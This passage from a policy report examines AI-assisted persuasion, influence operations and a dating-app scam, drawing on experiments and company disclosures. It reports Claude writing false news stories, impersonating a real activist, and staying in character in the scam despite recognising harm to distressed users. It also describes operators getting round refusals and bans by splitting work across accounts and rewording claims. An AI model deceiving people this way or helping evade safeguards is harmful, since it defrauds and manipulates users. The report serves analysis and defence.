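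Amazon's study of attack planning confirmed a material uplift only for radiological plans. In its nuclear exercise, Gupta and colleagues asked participants to plan how to acquire what they needed, transport it, cross an international border and protect themselves. They did not ask anyone to design or build a bomb, so the nuclear result concerns smuggling more than weapons engineering. Participants had taken at most two courses in nuclear science, so the result also does not show how much AI could help a state's engineers with an enrichment plant.

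A radiological weapon doesn't need fissile material, and hospitals and industry use other radioactive sources. This may be why help with planning made more difference for radiological weapons, although the study did not test that explanation. Licensing and guarding those sources would limit such an attack however much AI helped the planner.

The table compares the three main types of weapon. Its entries describe groups without a state behind them.

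| Weapon | Main barrier | What AI access control adds | Where a human check has most power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Practical laboratory work, especially working out why an experiment failed | Limits help with design and troubleshooting on hosted models | At DNA suppliers and automated laboratories |
| Chemical | Producing enough of the substance safely and spreading it | Limits help with production problems, but doesn't reach software on the user's own computer | At the sale or export of precursors, and when police follow up suspicious purchases |
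| Nuclear | Getting fissile material | Prevents little, but may reveal who is trying | Where governments store fissile material, and at the export of equipment for making it |

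## Can these safeguards stop manipulation at scale?

An influence operation needs messages, accounts to post them from and an audience, and ordinary AI models can help with much of this. It doesn't need fissile material, chemical precursors or DNA, so its operators never deal with the suppliers who might stop someone from building a weapon.

The harm is also hard to recognise in a single message. Anthropic's September report describes a person in Kenya who asked Claude for batches of 50 tweets, many of them praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Any Kenyan might honestly post one such tweet, but this person was deceptively posing as a crowd. The same person used the same template to advertise shops, so checking one request at a time would have revealed little evidence of manipulation.

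As with weapons, user-side approval fails because the person approving the messages wants them sent. Vetting users is harder than in biology. Few people need detailed help with viruses, but campaigners, charities, advertisers and health ministries have good reasons to want persuasive text.

### How persuasive are AI models?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 paid participants. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They talked with either a person or a leading AI model and were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

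| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers tried to give the debaters every advantage. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, they spent another eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them.

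The AI's lead seems to come from writing more text, faster. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A messaging platform could impose similar limits, but an AI that only matches an elite debater can still hold thousands of conversations at once.

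Inaccurate claims persuaded participants about as well as accurate ones and barely affected whether they thought the other party had lied.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 6.6 pence more.

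Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

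### How large a model does it take?

Restricting the strongest models offers limited protection because a model's persuasiveness depends on more than its size. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. A model trained with ten times as much computing power shifted opinions by about 1.6 points more. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial training.

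Telling a model to use facts and evidence also raised its average persuasive effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added only about 0.4 points, which is evidence against the concern that AI will persuade mainly by exploiting personal data.

The result most relevant to access control involves Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop. When the researchers added a second model to choose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn, the small model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

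An operator could not reproduce this with the small model alone, because a version of GPT-4o chose the replies. The researchers had trained that version on 56,283 conversations with paid participants. A government or a large company could collect similar data and use an open model to choose the replies, but a lone operator would find that expensive. Still, the small model shifted opinions by 6 points without a second model choosing its replies, and newer open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

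The most persuasive settings also tended to produce more falsehoods. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue from information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The falsehoods were probably a side effect, because telling another model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. A campaign that insists on accuracy might therefore lose little persuasiveness.

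### From one conversation to a whole population

A shift of 12.9 points among people paid to talk about politics is weak evidence of how much a campaign would change opinion across a country. If a campaign persuaded 1% of voters to have such a conversation, and it worked as well as in the experiments, the shift in average opinion would be about 0.13 points at first and 0.02 points ten months later. To matter, the campaign would have to reach far more people, reach them repeatedly, or concentrate on a very close contest.

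The hard part of mass manipulation is getting people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the number of people who encounter a message usually varies much more than its persuasiveness. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or whether people would tire of them.

Hundreds of millions of people talk to popular chatbots every week, which gives the companies that run them an audience that covert operators lack. A company could influence these people by deciding which positions its model will argue for. Provider-side review and access control don't restrain the provider itself. Reserving the most persuasive models for approved customers could make things worse by giving those customers an advantage over their rivals.

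### What influence operators have done with AI

In its September report, Anthropic covers nine influence operations and rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (a single community on one platform) to six. The scale measures how far material spreads, so a high rating does not show that anyone changed their mind.

| Main audience | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | How Anthropic found it | Rating |
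|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking operator working through a radio station | Tip from outside investigators | 4 |
| Readers on six continents | A French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | Own investigation | 2 |
| Malaysia | An Istanbul technology company with about 1,000 fake accounts | Own detection | 2 |
| Moldova, Latin America, Africa and RT's global viewers | Four people producing material for Russian state media | Own detection | None given |
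| Iran and other countries | People working for three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Own investigation | 3 |
| Rural Bangladesh | One person with 29 Claude accounts | Own investigation | 3 |
| Iranians at home and abroad | People linked to an exiled opposition group | Own investigation | 2 |
| Kenya | One person | Tip from OpenAI | 1 |
| Social media users and United Nations bodies | An operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Own investigation | 3 |

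Most of the material drew little or no genuine interest. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real people seem to have responded to them. The material reached the most people through state broadcasters that already had listeners.

OpenAI's cases are similar. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably Chinese, that tried to stir up anger about data centres and American tariffs. Most of the posts got almost no attention. In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed a supposed research institute whose website consisted largely of copied articles. Its ordinary posts had few views, although related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Google reported in January 2025 that Iranian groups accounted for about three-quarters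 of Gemini use by the influence operators it tracked.

The most successful operation relied heavily on people. In October 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts connected with a fake think tank in Latin America. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the local staff, like many Biopreparat employees, apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the think tank published was the staff's own research rather than AI-generated text.

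OpenAI rated this operation a five, the highest rating it has given so far, because politicians in several countries had probably responded to it. In one case, the operators claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that one such event took place, and that Polish coverage of it led a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

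Operators' claims about their results need caution. The Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find events they could take credit for, and Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* mentions misleading calculations that inflated the campaigns' results. The companies' reports also cover only the operations the companies found, so a campaign good enough to pass as genuine opinion might never appear in them.

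Most of the operations also used AI to write posts and articles, but the experiments found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. The group linked to the Iranian opposition did hold conversations. It had Claude imitate a real activist, using about 8,400 of his posts, and talk to his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to an AI. The group then used about 52,000 archived messages from these conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. People who trust the supposed speaker may be easier to persuade than the strangers in the experiments, but Anthropic's report does not say whether the conversations changed anyone's mind.

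### What did refusals and bans achieve?

Refusals blocked some of the worst requests but did not stop the campaigns. Claude refused to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants, an accusation that could have led security forces to act against them. The operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations.

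Claude produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for the Bangladeshi operator, even though the operator's software was called "fake_news_3.py" and the operator wrote that nobody knew the news was fake. A simple account review should have caught such open deception, but the operator had spread the work over 29 accounts.

Bans have the same limits here as in biology. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that returned after an earlier disruption and wrote prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. According to OpenAI, Chinese operators' own strategy favours open-weight models that they run themselves, and no AI company can ban anyone from using those.

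Investigations may do more good than the bans that follow them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that such activity rarely stays on one platform, so each company usually has only part of the evidence. Anthropic traced the French agency's 70 websites to one Claude account and published a technical marker that the sites shared, which other companies can use to find the rest of the network. The Russians in Latin America used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that this shortcut helped get them caught.

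### The dating apps that hired real people

The clearest case of AI deceiving people through conversation at scale is commercial. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run invented characters on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as entirely human. In two weeks of April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these characters talking to at least 25,000 people. The studio aimed the apps at Americans, who had to buy virtual coins to keep matching and chatting once they used up their allowance.

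Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, or up to 94 for each person contacted. If a human writer took a hypothetical 30 seconds per message, the same work would require about 250 full-time employees. The studio had instructed the characters never to admit they were automated and to lead each conversation through set stages. Its software also generated fake admirers and tracked which users were becoming suspicious.

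About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio recruited by invitation and paid for each message, video call and social media follow. They did things Claude could not, such as appearing live on camera. A user who tested the app might well meet one of them and so stop doubting the other profiles.

These workers also used another company's AI model, which suggested three replies for the worker to choose from. This put a human in the loop, but the worker's choice made the deception more convincing. Requiring a person to approve every AI-written message would have cost the studio some wages without protecting its customers.

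Claude's own safeguards did little to stop the deception. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing or companion app, and no single conversation showed that users were paying under false pretences. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, including some where users mentioned serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. Anthropic could have noticed the deception earlier only by comparing many conversations or checking how the studio advertised its apps.

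The studio accessed Claude through resellers that supplied a changing stock of accounts. Anthropic banned the accounts it could identify, warned the other AI companies involved, and gave Apple and Google details of how the apps had evaded their review. Anthropic's report does not say how much money users lost or whether the apps closed.

The case also makes the calculation about populations less reassuring. Few people want to discuss tax policy with a stranger for 14 minutes, but many lonely people will talk for weeks to someone they hope to meet. A political operator could use the same kind of relationship, though Anthropic reports no sign that this studio used it for politics.

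### Can the platforms catch what AI companies miss?

Social media companies control accounts and access to the audience, whichever model wrote the messages. The evidence on whether their checks stop determined operators is mostly discouraging.

#### Verifying accounts

Many platforms ask new users to confirm a phone number. Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, who track the market in ready-made verifications, found in 2025 that one cost about $0.26 with an American number and $4.93 with a Japanese one. Verifying a thousand fake accounts, as many as the Malaysian operation had, would therefore cost about $260 with American numbers or $4,930 with Japanese ones. Both sums are trivial for a government, although the higher one might deter a small fraudster. AI companies' phone checks also failed to stop the Iranian operators, who registered with foreign numbers.

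Stricter checks on business customers might not have helped either. The French advertising agency and the Turkish technology company were real firms, and an advertising agency has an obvious reason to want large amounts of persuasive text.

#### Detecting fake accounts

In 2019 the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Latvia, spent €300 on fake likes, comments, views and followers across four large platforms. Four weeks later, about four-fifths of the purchases were still online. The researchers also reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms, and 95% were still active three weeks later. The test shows how badly detection can fail, but it doesn't measure how well detection works now, because the platforms have since changed their systems.

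AI makes fake accounts harder to recognise by their writing. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer identified 1,140 AI-driven accounts on Twitter because some had posted a chatbot's refusals by mistake. Programs designed to recognise AI-written text could not tell these accounts from human ones. Behaviour is often a better clue. Anthropic noticed that the French agency's websites had published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. X also seems to have suspended accounts in one of the Chinese campaigns without help from OpenAI.

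#### Moderators and editors

Human moderators have no special ability to recognise AI-written text either. Over several months, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The volunteer moderators, whose rules required users to disclose AI use, learned of the experiment in 2025 when the researchers told them. It drew heavy criticism because the researchers had not asked users for consent.

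Editors should have a better chance, because they can question an author before publishing. Yet about a dozen outlets ran or syndicated nearly 100 articles by seven journalists the Iranian operators had invented. In at least one case, CNA reports, the platform's public account information placed the supposed Western journalist in Iran, so checking it would have raised doubts. A video call would have been another simple check, although experience with dating apps suggests that an operator could hire someone to take it. Better checks by editors would be worthwhile because false stories in established media reached more people than fake social media accounts did, according to KJZZ.

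#### Labels

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does not seem to make it less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford tested this with 1,601 Americans who read messages about public policy. Most believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly change how much the messages shifted their views. Hackenburg and colleagues also think there is only weak evidence that labels protect people.

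These results concern arguments, which readers can judge without knowing who wrote them. An AI label would matter much more on a dating app, where people pay to meet a real person. But a deceptive operator will not add one voluntarily, so the AI company or the platform has to add it.

The European Union's AI Act requires people who publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest to disclose that an AI produced it. This requirement does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The exemption makes sense for an honest newspaper, but it could also cover the Russian state media desks, because they had human editors too.

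### The price in anonymity and free speech

Stronger identity checks would make networks of fake accounts more expensive to run, but they would also endanger people who have good reason to stay anonymous. Anyone criticising a government that targets dissidents is safer if no platform holds a copy of their passport. One of the Chinese groups that OpenAI banned was trying to insult and discredit dissidents abroad. The network linked to the Iranian opposition compiled profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest histories.

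From 2007, a South Korean law required large websites to verify users' identities before letting them post. The communications regulator found that the share of malicious comments fell by only about one percentage point in the first year. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular services. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the law down in 2012, partly because it restricted free speech without clear benefits. The law targeted abuse rather than covert campaigns, so it is imperfect evidence, but it shows that identity checks can burden honest users and achieve little.

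Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a gentler alternative in 2024. A trusted body would give each person a digital credential proving that they are a real, distinct person without revealing who they are. This would prevent one operator from inventing a thousand people, but not from renting a thousand people's credentials, and the dating apps show that people will lend their faces to a deception for small payments.

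Removing messages for being manipulative raises a different objection, because people rarely agree on what counts as manipulation. The Kenyan tweets expressed ordinary political opinions. A government with the power to suppress manipulative speech might not judge it neutrally and could use that power against its critics. The company behind the Malaysian operation marketed its platform as a defence against disinformation and sought a contract with the national communications regulator, apparently without success.

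Platforms can avoid much of this problem by acting against false identities and hidden coordination, whatever opinions the accounts express. They would still make mistakes, since real supporters also copy slogans and post at the same time. Users who lose an account therefore need a quick way to appeal to a person. Handling these appeals is probably the most useful role for human review here.

### Harmful manipulation in the EU code of practice

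CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats harmful manipulation as one of four risks a company must always assess, along with loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code defines harmful manipulation broadly as using persuasion, deception or personalised targeting to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the company must work out how this could happen and reduce any risk it finds unacceptable.

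Companies disagree about whether to track manipulation as a dangerous capability. OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and now handles it through its usage rules. Google DeepMind added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation that September. The experiments support some concern about what models can do, but there is little sign so far that actual operations have persuaded people on a mass scale.

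The voluntary code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training Llama-3.1-8B took about a thirteenth of that. A company could follow the code while someone else ran a persuasive campaign with a model too small for the code to cover.

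A separate article of the Act prohibits AI systems of any size from using deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. It could apply to something like the dating apps if they operated in Europe. To enforce it, regulators would have to find the operator, and most operators in these reports worked from countries where European regulators have no power.
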